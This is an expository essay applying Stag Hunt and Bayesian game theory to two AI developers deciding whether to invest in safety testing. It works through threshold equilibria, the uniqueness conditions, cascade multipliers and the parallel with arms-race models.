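# The Stag Hunt with private costs: when developers follow a threshold in deciding whether to invest in safety testing

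## The Stag Hunt between two developers

The Stag Hunt is a game in which all players do best by joining a common effort, but a player who joins alone does worse than one who stays out. Game theorists use it to model cooperation that needs trust. Here the players are two companies that develop AI systems, and the common effort is safety testing. Before releasing a model, a developer can pay people to search it for dangerous abilities and faults, or save the money and time. Each would test if it could count on the other to test too. But neither knows how costly testing is for its rival, so each has to guess what the other will do.

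The name comes from a passage in the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), where Rousseau imagines early humans hunting a deer. Each man understands that he must keep his position, but if a hare passes within reach he chases it, with little concern that his companions will lose the deer. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis applied the story to arms races. Disarming together corresponds to catching the stag, and the worst outcome for a state is to be disarmed while another state is armed. Economists who later worked on this arms-race version developed much of the theory that applies to the testing game.

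### Payoffs and equilibria

The two developers each choose Test or Skip, once and at the same time. A developer that skips gets 0. A developer that tests pays a cost c. If its rival also tests, it gains A, for a payoff of A − c. If its rival skips, it also loses L, for a payoff of −L − c. A can be thought of as the trust that customers and regulators extend to an industry in which everyone tests, and L as the sales that a careful developer loses to a rival that launches first. In the running example, A = 6, L = 4 and both developers have a cost of 2. Each entry below is the payoff of the developer choosing the row.

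| | The other tests | The other skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Test** | A − c = 4 | −L − c = −6 |
| **Skip** | 0 | 0 |

The sum S = A + L, here 10, measures how much the rival's choice changes the value of testing. Since S is positive, testing becomes more attractive as the rival becomes more likely to test. Economists call such actions strategic complements. They would be strategic substitutes if testing became less attractive as the rival became more likely to test.

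A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither developer gains by changing its own choice alone. When testing costs each developer 2, the game has two equilibria. If both test, each gets 4 and would get 0 by switching to Skip. If both skip, each gets 0 and would get −6 by switching to Test. A mismatched pair is not an equilibrium, because the tester would gain 6 by switching to Skip and the skipper would gain 4 by switching to Test. The same two equilibria exist whenever both costs lie between −L and A, here −4 and 6.

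Which of the two actions a developer prefers therefore depends on what it expects. Suppose it believes that its rival will test with probability p. Testing then yields on average

p(A − c) + (1 − p)(−L − c) = pS − L − c,

and skipping yields 0. The developer is indifferent at

p = (c + L)/(A + L) = (2 + 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.6,

and tests only if its confidence is higher than that. A developer that is 55 percent sure of its rival expects to lose half a unit by testing, so it skips, even though it thinks the rival will probably test and even though joint testing is the best outcome for both. (There is also a third equilibrium, in which each developer randomises and tests with probability exactly 0.6. It is a fragile one: if either becomes slightly more confident in the other, it tests for certain, and if slightly less, it skips.)

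Jervis argued that cooperation becomes more likely when the gain from mutual cooperation rises or the loss from being exploited falls, and the formula quantifies both effects. Raising A from 6 to 8 lowers the required confidence from 0.6 to 0.5, as does cutting L from 4 to 2. Cutting the cost of testing by the same two units, from 2 to 0, lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4, because a cheaper test helps the developer whether or not the rival tests, whereas a change in A or L matters in only one of those cases.

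### Efficient yet risky

Joint testing is efficient, since both developers get 4 instead of 0 and no other pair of choices gives either of them more. Game theorists call an equilibrium that every player prefers to the others payoff-dominant, and many would say that sensible players simply choose it. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, Eric van Damme and Hans Carlsson (1993) give the usual argument for this view, which relies on an idea of Thomas Schelling's. The players know that they would persuade each other to choose the better equilibrium if they could talk, so they can reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson find this unconvincing because it nearly assumes that the players reason as a group. They give the example of a bet that pays $10,000 if a second person, whom one cannot contact, accepts a similar bet, and loses $90,000 if that person declines.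 The better equilibrium is again for both to accept, but accepting makes sense only for someone at least 90 percent sure that the other person will too, and many people would hesitate.

The concept of risk dominance captures this hesitation. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the better one for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either. At p = 1/2, testing yields (A − L)/2 − c, so Test is risk-dominant only if c is below (A − L)/2, which is 1 in the example. A developer with a cost of 2 expects −1 from testing at even odds, so Skip is risk-dominant even though joint testing is payoff-dominant. The philosopher Brian Skyrms describes the same conflict in *The Stag Hunt* (2001), where hunters get 3 for certain from a hare, 4 from a share of a stag, and nothing from hunting stag alone. At even odds, hunting stag is worth 2 on average, less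 than the hare. Skyrms adds that rational hunters may still coordinate on the stag but need a measure of trust to do so.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who developed risk dominance in a 1988 book, arrived at even odds by a longer argument, which van Damme and Carlsson set out. In it, an outside observer does not know how confident each developer is that the other will test, and treats every level of confidence between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A developer with a cost of 2 tests only if its confidence is above 0.6, so the observer forecasts that it will test with probability 0.4. If the developers adopt that forecast, their confidence is too low and both skip testing. For any cost, the forecast is one minus the confidence needed, so it is high enough only when the confidence needed is below one half. This argument describes how expectations might form, and does not prove that rational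 developers skip testing. Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, though Harsanyi gave up that ranking in 1995.

When the two developers have different costs and each knows the other's, joint testing is the risk-dominant equilibrium if the two costs add up to less than A − L, which is 2 here. Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström's *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (2009) states this rule for an arms race. One developer's low cost can therefore offset the other's high cost. Costs of −1 and 2 satisfy the rule, but costs of 1 and 2 do not.

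Changing one payoff turns this game into the Prisoner's Dilemma, the more famous model of failed cooperation. Suppose a developer that skips testing while its rival tests gets 7 instead of 0, perhaps because it takes over the rival's customers. Skipping is then better whether the rival tests (7 against 4) or skips (0 against −6). Joint skipping becomes the only equilibrium, however confident each developer is that the other will test, though both would still prefer joint testing. Repetition can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. In an example from Skyrms, each round has a 60 percent chance of being followed by another, and the repeated game is a Stag Hunt when the players choose only between "always defect" and "cooperate until the other defects". The game AI companies face may depend on how dangerous it is to cut corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised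 AI Race Experiment* (2026) models a race in which players choose between always developing safely and always developing unsafely. As the risk rises, the game goes from one unsafe equilibrium to two equilibria, and then to one safe equilibrium.

### Costs that only the developer knows

The analysis so far assumed that each developer knows the other's cost. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, dropped this assumption for arms races. In their game, two states each decide whether to build new weapons, and each knows its own cost of building them but not the other's. The cost can be the price of the weapons minus a private benefit, such as the prestige of leading a nuclear power or the favour of an important constituency, and an outsider has little hope of measuring either.

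The cost of testing, c, is also a net figure. It equals what the developer spends on staff and computing and loses through delay, minus any benefit that testing brings it regardless of the rival's choice. If testing costs 3 and this benefit is 1, then c = 2, as in the example. If the benefit is 5, it exceeds the cost and c = −2.

Customers are one source of such a benefit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, with travel agencies as the example. If an agency's chatbot gives a traveller unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency is willing to pay the supplier for additional safety training. The supplier then earns something from safety even if nobody blames it for the accident. It may still invest too little, because its fees are less than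 the full value it creates. The model covers only these lesser errors, not catastrophes, so it gives no reason to think that customers will pay for tests for catastrophic risks.

Liability is another source of benefit from testing, because a developer that has to pay for the harm its model does saves money with every fault it finds before release. The developer's own values can also matter. Its founders may be unwilling to release an untested model, or its best researchers may threaten to leave if the company releases one. These benefits differ from company to company, and a rival can only estimate them.

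A developer's private cost is called its type. The table shows how much types can differ when A = 6 and L = 4.

| Cost type c | Payoff if both test | Payoff if it tests alone | Confidence needed to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 11 | 1 | none |
| −2 | 8 | −2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 6 | −4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 5 | −5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | −6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1 | −9 | 0.9 |
| 7 | −1 | −11 | no confidence is enough |

In the first and last rows, the developer's choice doesn't depend on what the other developer does. A committed tester, whose cost is below −L, always tests, and a committed skipper, whose cost is above A, always skips. In the arms-race literature, Baliga and Sjöström call the corresponding types dominant-strategy doves and dominant-strategy hawks. They call the types in between coordination types, because these want to match the other player's action. A developer can have a negative cost and still not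 be a committed tester. At c = −2, the private benefits of testing exceed its expense, but the developer still loses 2 if it tests alone, so it skips if it is sure enough that its rival will skip.

A developer that doesn't know its rival's type needs some idea of which types are likely. The standard treatment is Harsanyi's (1967) *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, which mostly assumes that the players' different beliefs all derive from one probability distribution, now called the common prior. In the testing game, the prior is a distribution F of costs, where F(k) is the chance that a cost is below k. Both developers know F, and each knows that the other knows it. Each has a cost drawn at random from F and sees only its own.

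The two developers' costs are drawn independently until the case of correlated costs, so a developer learns nothing about its rival's cost from its own. Baliga and Sjöström defend the same assumption for states by arguing that the costs and benefits of arming depend on moral, political and economic considerations peculiar to one country or leader. For AI developers, the assumption is plausible where costs depend on the founders' values or on a particular set of customers. It is less plausible where both developers answer to the same regulator or discover at the same time that a kind of test is harder than they thought.

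With private costs, a strategy is a rule that assigns Test or Skip to every type. The rule must cover every type because a developer's rival cannot observe its cost. Even if the developer's cost is 2, the rival cannot tell this apart from a cost of −5 and has to consider what the developer would do in either case. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a pair of such rules in which every type of each developer makes its best choice, given F and the other developer's rule.

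A threshold strategy is a particularly simple rule: test if the cost is below some number k, and skip if it is above. When costs are independent, a developer can confine itself to rules of this kind. All its types hold the same belief p about the rival, since their own costs tell them nothing about it. For each of them testing is worth pS − L − c, which falls by one unit with every unit of cost. So if a type with a cost of 2 is willing to test, every cheaper type strictly prefers to. The best response to a belief p is therefore a threshold at

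k = pS − L,

which is 1 for a developer that thinks its rival equally likely to test or skip, and 2 for one with a confidence of 0.6. As p runs from 0 to 1 the threshold moves from −4 to 6, and it never passes either end, because beyond them are the committed types, whose choices do not depend on p. It follows that every equilibrium of this game is a threshold equilibrium, one in which both developers follow thresholds. If some types test and others skip, the equilibrium is interior.

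In equilibrium, p must equal the chance that the rival's cost is below the rival's threshold. The rival sets that threshold by the same calculation, using its own belief about the first developer. A developer with a threshold of 2 must believe that its rival tests with probability 0.6, and that belief is correct only if the rival's cost has a 60 percent chance of being below the rival's threshold. If both developers use the same threshold k, their beliefs about each other are correct only if k = S·F(k) − L. The number of solutions depends on the prior.

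## Uniform costs with committed types at both ends

Suppose that both developers regard every cost between −6 and 8 as equally likely. The prior is then uniform on the support [a, b] = [−6, 8], its width w is 14, and the chance that a cost is below k is

F(k) = (k − a)/w = (k + 6)/14.

With A = 6 and L = 4, developers with costs below −4 are committed testers, who test no matter what, and those with costs above 6 are committed skippers, who skip no matter what. Each group covers 2 of the 14 units in the cost range, so a developer believes its rival is a committed tester with probability 1/7, a committed skipper with probability 1/7, and a coordination type with probability 5/7.

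When both developers had a known cost of 2, joint testing and joint skipping were both equilibria. Under this prior the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which each developer tests if its cost is below 1. Some steps of the proof work for any prior.

### Why every equilibrium is a threshold equilibrium

With independent costs, a developer's best response is a threshold at k = pS − L, where p is the overall chance, in its belief, that the rival tests. This holds even if the rival doesn't use a threshold itself. The rival might test at costs between −3 and 0 and again at costs above 5, or toss a coin at some costs, but averaging over the prior reduces any such rule to a single p. In an equilibrium each developer's rule is a best response to the other's, so both rules are thresholds.

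A perverse rival that tests only when its cost is above 1 tests half the time, so the best response is to test when one's own cost is below 1. The best response is the same against a rival that tests when its cost is below 1. But the perverse rule is never a best response to any strategy, so it cannot be part of an equilibrium.

A type whose cost is exactly k is indifferent, so it can choose either action. Under a continuous prior, a cost of exactly k has probability zero, so this choice doesn't affect anyone's belief. In *Pure Bayesian Nash Equilibrium for Bayesian Games with Multidimensional Vector Types*, Huot and Edalat (2023) prove a more general version. They allow any number of players, and each type can consist of several numbers, such as the weights a company gives to its reputation and its market share. With two actions, independent types and payoffs linear in the type, every best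 response is again a threshold strategy. Under a mild condition, players who randomise at the threshold can switch to a fixed action there without disturbing the equilibrium.

For simplicity, a developer's cost lowers its payoff from testing by the same amount whether the rival tests or skips. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that the corresponding assumption in their first arms-race paper loses some generality. For example, a delay might hurt a careful developer more when its rival has already launched. The net gain from testing would still fall as the cost rises, so developers would still use thresholds, but the boundary would no longer be at pS − L.

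### Why an equilibrium exists

Two developers with the same threshold k are in equilibrium only if k is the best reply to itself:

k = S·F(k) − L.

The equation has a solution by continuity. If the rival's threshold is −4, only its committed testers test, so it tests with probability 1/7. The best reply is then a threshold of 10/7 − 4 ≈ −2.57, which is higher than the rival's. If the rival's threshold is 6, everyone except its committed skippers tests, so it tests with probability 6/7. The best reply is then about 4.57, which is lower than the rival's. Because the best reply changes continuously with the rival's threshold, the two must be equal somewhere between −4 and 6.

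The same argument works for any continuous prior. The best reply to a threshold of −L can't be lower than −L, and the best reply to a threshold of A can't be higher than A. When committed types exist at both ends, the solution lies strictly between these limits and the equilibrium is interior. Baliga and Sjöström use this short proof for independent types in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*. Their 2009 proof also covers developers with different priors. In it, they pick a threshold for one developer, let the other respond to it, and check whether the first developer's type at the threshold would gain by switching actions. This gain varies continuously with the chosen threshold. If the gain is zero at some threshold, that threshold and the response to it form an equilibrium. If the gain never changes sign, there is an equilibrium in which the first developer takes the same action whatever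 its type.

Continuity simplifies the argument but is not essential. If many developers had exactly the same cost, F would jump upwards at that cost, and so would the best reply. In *Strategic complementarity in games*, a survey of games in which actions reinforce one another, Vives and Vravosinos (2024) point out that a function from an interval into itself must still meet the diagonal if it has no downward jumps. The best reply in the testing game never jumps down, because testing is always more attractive when the rival tests over a wider range of costs.

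### The threshold under a uniform prior

For a uniform prior the threshold equation is linear:

k = S(k − a)/w − L.

Multiplying by w and collecting the terms in k gives

k = (S·a + L·w)/(S − w),

provided that w and S differ. In the example this is (−60 + 56)/(10 − 14) = 1. Seven of the 14 units of cost lie below 1, so each developer tests with probability 0.5. A developer with a cost of exactly 1 gets 5 if its rival tests and −5 if it doesn't, and at even odds it is indifferent, as it should be.

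Putting this threshold back into F gives a simpler expression for the chance that a developer tests:

F(k) = (−L − a)/(w − S).

The numerator is the width of the committed testers' cost range. The denominator is the combined width of the two committed ranges, since the coordination types between them occupy exactly S units. So the chance of testing equals the committed testers' share of all committed types, here 2/4. The coordination types, though far more numerous, split in the same proportion, with those whose costs are from −4 to 1 testing and those from 1 to 6 skipping.

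The threshold of 1 is also the cost below which Test is risk-dominant when both developers have the same known cost. This is a coincidence that arises because the two committed ranges are equally wide, so in equilibrium each developer believes its rival will test with probability exactly 1/2. If the support were [−5, 9], the threshold would be −1.5, and a developer with a cost of 0 would skip even though Test is risk-dominant at that cost. Baliga and Sjöström say more generally that risk dominance plays no role in their own game, in which players receive no signal of each other's payoffs.

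These results translate into the arms-race model of 2009. The hawkish action in that model corresponds to Skip and the dovish action to Test. Each player's hostility parameter corresponds to c − A, so a developer with a high cost of testing is like a hostile state. S corresponds to the harm a state suffers if it is dovish while the other is hawkish, minus the harm it suffers if both are hawkish. For independent types with a uniform prior, Baliga and Sjöström find a single equilibrium whenever the width of the support exceeds this difference. The example meets this condition, since the width is 14 and S = 10. When the two players have the same prior, their solution puts the cutoff in the example at a hostility of −5, and adding A = 6 gives a cost of 1.

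### Why there is only one

Let the rival's threshold be k₂ and the developer's best reply k₁. Under the uniform prior,

k₁ = S(k₂ − a)/w − L,

which in the example is k₁ = (5/7)k₂ + 2/7. Plotted against k₂, the best reply is a straight line with slope S/w. If the rival raises its threshold by one unit, it becomes more likely to test by 1/w, and this makes testing more valuable to the developer by S/w.

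This slope is below 1 when there are committed types at both ends. Committed testers exist only if a is below −L, and committed skippers only if b is above A, so the support contains the interval from −L to A and extends past it on each side. That interval has length S, so w is greater than S. The best-reply line begins above the diagonal and ends below it, so they cross, and two straight lines with different slopes can't meet twice. There is therefore exactly one solution with equal thresholds.

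An equilibrium could still have unequal thresholds, with a trusting developer facing a cautious one. In that case each threshold would be the best reply to the other:

k₁ = S(k₂ − a)/w − L and k₂ = S(k₁ − a)/w − L.

Both thresholds lie between −4 and 6, inside the support, so the linear formula applies to each. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

k₁ − k₂ = −(S/w)(k₁ − k₂).

Only zero equals a negative multiple of itself, so k₁ = k₂. If the thresholds differed, the developer with the higher threshold would be more likely to test. Its rival would then have more reason to test and should have the higher threshold, which is a contradiction. This argument does not require a uniform prior. Vives and Vravosinos state the general result that a symmetric game has only symmetric equilibria when actions are strict strategic complements and each player's strategies can be ranked along a line.

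To see why the slope must be below 1, suppose that both developers become a little more cautious and lower their thresholds from 1 to 0. For a developer with a cost of 0, the rival's probability of testing has fallen by 1/14, which lowers the value of testing by 10/14, or 0.71. But its cost is one unit lower than that of the old threshold type, which was indifferent, so it still gains 0.29 by testing. Types slightly above it also gain, so the thresholds move back up. If the support were only 8 units wide, the same step would lower the value of testing by 10/8, or 1.25, which is more than the one-unit difference in cost, and the thresholds would keep falling. Baliga and Sjöström use this stability test to explain their own condition, which for independent types requires the density of the prior to be below 1/S everywhere. A uniform prior has density 1/w, so the condition is again w > S.

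Mason and Valentinyi (2007), in *The Existence and Uniqueness of Monotone Pure Strategy Equilibrium in Bayesian Games*, derive the same condition in a different way. They compare how strongly a player's own type affects its net gain with how strongly the rival's strategy does. In the testing game, one unit of the developer's own cost changes the net gain by 1, and one unit of the rival's threshold changes it by S/w. When the effect of the player's own type is larger, the best replies to any two rival thresholds are closer together than the thresholds themselves. Repeated best replies therefore converge to the same threshold from any starting point. If a developer's threshold is 3, the best reply is 2.43, the best reply to that is 2.02, and so on down to 1. Their theorem doesn't assume committed types or strategic complements, but in the testing game a support wider than S always includes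 committed types at one end or both.

### Elimination from both ends

In equilibrium, each developer has correct beliefs about the other's rule, but nothing so far explains how it forms them. With committed types at both ends, each developer can work out the other's rule if it knows the payoffs and the prior, and knows that the rival is rational, that the rival knows the same about it, and so on.

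Committed types ignore their beliefs about the rival: those with costs below −4 always test, and those with costs above 6 always skip. Each developer therefore knows that its rival tests with a probability of at least 1/7 and at most 6/7. A developer with a cost below 10/7 − 4 = −2.57 will test even if that probability is only 1/7, and one with a cost above 4.57 will skip even if it is 6/7. Given these choices, the rival tests with a probability of at least 0.245 and at most 0.755, which settles the choice for a further band of types at each end.

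| Round | Types that must test | Types that must skip | Share still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below −4 | above 6 | 71% |
| 2 | below −2.57 | above 4.57 | 51% |
| 3 | below −1.55 | above 3.55 | 36% |
| 4 | below −0.82 | above 2.82 | 26% |
| 5 | below −0.30 | above 2.30 | 19% |

Each round shrinks the undecided range to 5/7 of its previous width, because the best-reply line has slope 5/7. Both boundaries converge to 1.

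Baliga and Sjöström describe the same process in the arms race as two cascades. Fear of committed hawks makes the types next to them hawkish, which frightens the types next to those, while a dovish cascade spreads from the other end. When both cascades start, neither can cover the whole range, and with enough uncertainty about types they meet and leave no type undecided. In the testing game, the possibility of a committed tester reassures developers with low costs, and their testing reassures those with slightly higher costs. The possibility of a committed skipper deters developers with high costs, and their skipping deters those with slightly lower costs.

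Vives and Vravosinos report Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's result that, when actions are strategic complements, the highest and lowest equilibria are also the highest and lowest strategies to survive elimination. A unique equilibrium is therefore the only strategy that survives.

A developer with a cost of 2 does not learn until the sixth round that it should skip testing. By then it is relying on a long chain of assumptions about what its rival thinks it thinks, and if any of them fails, its choice is left open. Companies that meet repeatedly may not need this reasoning. The survey by Vives and Vravosinos also covers players who respond to what the other did last, or who adapt gradually in other ways, and they also end up at the equilibrium if it is unique. In the testing game, both developers would have to face many such decisions, with new costs each time, and observe how often the other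 tests.

### How a small rise in costs spreads

Suppose that testing becomes one unit more expensive for everyone, perhaps because new models take more computing power to test, and both developers know it. The support moves from [−6, 8] to [−5, 9]. If each developer still expected the other to test half the time, it would keep its threshold of 1. The chance of a cost below 1 is now 6/14, so the direct effect would be a 7-point drop in testing, from 50 percent to 43 percent.

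But the developers no longer expect 50 percent. A confidence of 43 percent justifies a threshold of only 0.29, and with that threshold a developer tests 38 percent of the time. This in turn justifies a threshold of −0.22 and testing 34 percent of the time. The drops get smaller, each being 5/7 of the one before, and they add up to 25 points. In the new equilibrium the threshold is −1.5 and each developer tests with probability 0.25. A change in costs that by itself would have cut testing by 7 points cuts it by 25, or 3.5 times as much. The multiplier is

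1/(1 − S/w) = w/(w − S) = 14/4 = 3.5.

If costs rise by two units instead of one, testing stops. The support becomes [−4, 10], which contains no committed testers, and the threshold falls to −4, the lowest possible cost. Yet 71 percent of types still have costs below 6 and would test if they were sure the other developer would too. The multiplier is equally strong in the other direction, so a subsidy of one unit per test raises the chance of testing to 75 percent, and a subsidy of two units raises it to 100 percent.

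The spread depends on both developers knowing about the change. If one developer's costs rise by a unit and its rival never finds out, the rival keeps testing half the time, so the developer keeps its threshold of 1 and only the direct effect of 7 points remains.

The table compares this with changes in the other payoffs. The last column is the width of the committed testers' range divided by the combined width of both committed ranges.

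| Change | Committed testers' range | Committed skippers' range | Threshold | Chance of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| All costs rise by 1 | 1 | 3 | −1.5 | 25% |
| All costs rise by 2 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0% |
| All costs fall by 1 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 75% |
| A rises from 6 to 7 | 2 | 1 | 3.33 | 67% |
| L falls from 4 to 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 60% |

When the rival is equally likely to test or not, raising A by one unit and cutting L by one unit are each worth half a unit to a developer, but they lead to different equilibria. Raising A makes the rival's choice matter more, so S rises to 11 and the multiplier to 4.7, while cutting L makes it matter less, so S falls to 9 and the multiplier to 2.8. In this example, rewarding developers when everyone tests therefore increases testing more than protecting a developer that tests alone. The larger multiplier would also magnify the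 effect of any later rise in costs.

The multiplier also depends on how uncertain the developers are about each other's costs. If the support stays centred on 1, each developer tests half the time, and only the width of the support changes the multiplier. With a support of [−9, 11] the multiplier is 2, and a one-unit rise in costs cuts testing from 50 to 40 percent. With a support of [−4.5, 6.5] the multiplier is 11, and a half-unit rise ends testing. Two industries with the same rate of testing can therefore differ greatly in how much a rise in costs reduces it.

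*On payoff heterogeneity in games with strategic complementarities* gives two reasons why differences between players weaken this kind of feedback in choices between two options. Some players move to the extremes, where others no longer influence them, and aggregate behaviour becomes smoother than any individual's. Both reasons apply here, because a wider support contains more committed types and also spreads out the coordination types, so that a given shift in the threshold changes fewer decisions. The paper adds that such smoothing need not remove the feedback or guarantee a single equilibrium. Under the prior on [−6, 8] it does guarantee one, but considerable feedback remains, with a multiplier of 3.5. Morris and Shin, in *Heterogeneity and Uniqueness in Interaction Games*, likewise treat differences between players as the common source of uniqueness in several families of games with strategic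 complements, and study the role of such multipliers.

### Pairs that miss out on joint testing

Each developer tests half the time and the costs are independent, so both test in 25 percent of pairs. Both developers would do better if both tested than if both skipped whenever both costs are below 6, which happens in (12/14)², or 73 percent, of pairs. That leaves 48 percent of all pairs in which both would gain from testing together but don't. In 36 percent of all pairs only one of them tests, and in 13 percent neither does (figures are rounded). A developer with a cost of 0 that tests alone loses 4, and its rival may well have had a cost of 3 and would have gained from joining it.

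A promise to test whenever the cost is below 6 would not solve the problem. Even if every developer with a cost below 6 kept the promise, one rival in seven would be committed to skipping the tests. With a 6/7 chance that the rival tests, testing is worthwhile only for costs below 4.57, so developers with costs between 4.57 and 6 would break the promise. Anticipating this, those with costs just below 4.57 would break it too, and the threshold would fall back to 1.

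In equilibrium, a developer's payoff averages 1.75 over its possible costs. If a binding rule made both developers test whatever their costs, each would get 6 − c, which averages 5, so a developer that didn't yet know its cost would favour the rule. Every type with a cost below 6 would be better off under the rule, but committed skippers would lose up to 2 units each and would oppose it if they already knew their type.

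## Uniform costs with committed types at one end or neither

On [−6, 8], committed testers at the bottom of the cost range raise the threshold, committed skippers at the top lower it, and the two effects balance at 1. Some other cost ranges contain only one of these groups, or neither. For example, there are no committed testers if no developer would gain by being the only one to test. A uniform prior makes every such case solvable because the best reply is still a straight line.

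### The ends of the best-reply line

As the rival's threshold rises from the lowest possible cost a to the highest possible cost b, the developer's best reply rises in a straight line from −L to A, here from −4 to 6. Equilibria lie where this line meets the diagonal, so checking the two ends is enough.

If the rival never tests, a developer's best reply is to test only when its cost is below a threshold of −4. Joint skipping is therefore an equilibrium if all costs are above −4, but not if some are below it, because developers with those costs are committed to testing whatever the rival does. If the rival always tests, the best reply is a threshold of 6. Joint testing is therefore an equilibrium if all costs are below 6, but not if some are above it, because developers with those costs are committed to skipping.

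| Support | Width | Committed testers | Committed skippers | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−6, 8] | 14 | 14.3% | 14.3% | one: threshold at 1 |
| [0, 6.5] | 6.5 | none | 7.7% | one: nobody tests |
| [−5, 4] | 9 | 11.1% | none | one: everyone tests |
| [0, 5] | 5 | none | none | three: everyone tests, nobody tests, unstable threshold at 4 |
| [−4, 6] | 10 | none | none | every threshold from −4 to 6 |

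On [0, 6.5] the line starts and ends below the diagonal, so the best reply to any threshold the rival uses is a lower one. On [−5, 4] the line is above the diagonal throughout. A developer there knows that the rival will test with probability at least 1/9, which is enough for types with costs up to −2.89 to test. Including those types raises the probability enough for types with costs up to −1.65 to test. After a few more rounds of this reasoning, even a developer with a cost of 4, who must be at least 80% confident that the rival will test, is sure enough to test.

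On [−4, 6] the line coincides with the diagonal, so every threshold is the best reply to itself. Even a slight change in the range of costs or in the payoffs is enough to make the line differ from the diagonal. Unequal thresholds remain impossible in every row, for the same reason as on [−6, 8].

A uniform prior therefore gives a single equilibrium exactly when some types are committed. A width above S = 10, as on [−6, 8], is sufficient but not necessary, since the narrower intervals [0, 6.5] and [−5, 4] also give a single equilibrium. In their 2009 paper, Baliga and Sjöström interpret the one-sided cases as an unopposed spiral. If committed hawks may exist but committed doves cannot, the hawkish spiral spreads through all the types.

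### Three equilibria and a tipping point

When costs lie between 0 and 5, every type would test if it were sure its rival would too, and no type would test alone. Both developers know this, so they face the same problem as two developers with known costs of 2. It is an equilibrium for both to test and also for both to skip testing, and private information does not rule out either one.

At the third equilibrium, each developer tests when its cost is below 4, which happens with probability 0.8. A developer with a cost of 4 is indifferent, because it is willing to test only if its rival tests with at least that probability. But the best-reply line now has a slope of S/w = 2, so any departure from 4 doubles with each reply. If the rival's threshold is 3.9, the best reply is 3.8, the next is 3.6, and after a few more steps nobody tests. If the rival's threshold is 4.1, the replies rise until everyone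 tests.

This equilibrium is also strange in that more expensive tests lead to more testing. If all costs rise by 0.5, the threshold at which a developer is indifferent rises from 4 to 5, and the chance of testing rises from 80 to 90 percent. It makes more sense to treat the unstable equilibrium as a tipping point. Repeated best replies lead to joint testing if each developer's confidence that the other will test starts above 80 percent, and to joint skipping if it starts below. When costs rise, developers need more confidence in each other to end up testing.

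### How a few committed skippers stop all testing

Widening the cost range from [0, 5] to [0, 6.5] adds types with costs above 6, which make up 0.5/6.5, or 7.7 percent, of all types. In the only equilibrium nobody tests, even though in 85 percent of pairs both developers have costs below 6 and would gain from testing together.

The elimination argument starts from the committed skippers, because of whom no developer can be more than 92 percent sure that its rival will test. A developer with a cost of 5.5 needs to be 95 percent sure, so it skips. So does every other developer with a cost above 5.23, the highest cost at which 92 percent confidence justifies testing. Once all these types skip, the rival tests with a probability of at most 80 percent, which lowers the highest cost that justifies testing, and the same reasoning repeats.

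| Round | Types that must skip | Highest possible chance that the rival tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 6 | 92% |
| 2 | above 5.23 | 80% |
| 3 | above 4.05 | 62% |
| 4 | above 2.23 | 34% |
| 5 | all | 0% |

In round 5, the best reply to a 34 percent chance of testing is a threshold of −0.57, which is below the lowest possible cost. Each fall in the threshold is 1.54 times the one before, since S/w = 10/6.5. The falls keep growing until the threshold passes the lowest possible cost, whereas on [−6, 8] the ratio was 5/7 and they shrank.

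When committed skippers are rarer, testing still stops completely, but the elimination takes more rounds. If the highest possible cost is 6.01, about one type in 600 is a committed skipper and the elimination takes twelve rounds. If the highest possible cost is exactly 6, the elimination never starts and joint testing is an equilibrium again. A tiny difference in the costs developers think possible can therefore decide whether joint testing is an equilibrium.

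### The arms race behind the example

The collapse on [0, 6.5] is a special case of Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 model, in which each of two states privately knows its cost x of building new weapons. A state gains μ from having the more advanced arsenal if only it builds, and loses d if only the other state builds.

| | The other builds | The other does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −x | μ − x |
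| **Do not build** | −d | 0 |

The costs are independent draws from a continuous distribution between 0 and some maximum below d, so every state prefers to build if it is sure that the other will. A state whose cost is below μ builds whatever the other does, but such states are rare when μ is small. A state with a higher cost prefers not to build if it is sure that the other won't.

Build corresponds to Skip in the testing game, and restraint corresponds to Test. If the other state refrains, the payoff from restraint minus the payoff from building is x − μ, which corresponds to A − c. If the other state builds, the difference is x − d, which is negative and corresponds to −L − c. So S = d − μ and c = A + μ − x. This reverses the order of the types, so a state with a high weapons cost corresponds to a developer with a low testing cost. With d = 10.5, μ = 0.5 and weapons costs uniform between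 0 and 6.5, the result is exactly the testing game on [0, 6.5].

The translation preserves each type's choice but not its welfare. In the arms race, even a state that always builds prefers joint restraint to joint building, because it saves the price of the weapons. In the testing game, a committed skipper with a cost of 6.3 gets 0 if both skip and −0.3 if both test, so it prefers joint skipping to joint testing.

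Baliga and Sjöström's central assumption about the distribution of costs is the multiplier condition. If G(x) is the chance that a state's cost of weapons is below x, the condition requires

G(x)·d ≥ x

for every possible x. In terms of testing costs, this becomes

F(k) ≤ (k + L)/(b + L)

for every k in the support. To see what it means, recall that a developer with a cost of k needs a confidence of (k + L)/S. Because there are committed skippers, b is greater than A, so b + L is greater than S and the bound is lower than the confidence needed. Under the condition, then, the chance that a rival has a cost below k is always too small to satisfy a developer whose own cost is k. On [0, 6.5], a developer with a cost of 3.25 needs a confidence of 0.725. If only cheaper types test, its confidence is 0.5, so it skips. The same is true of every other type, and no threshold can hold.

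Their Theorem 1 shows that if the multiplier condition holds, then for any positive μ, however small, the game has a unique equilibrium, in which every type builds. If the condition fails, then for small enough μ there is also an equilibrium in which some types refrain. In the testing game, raising A towards b lowers μ because it reduces the number of committed skippers.

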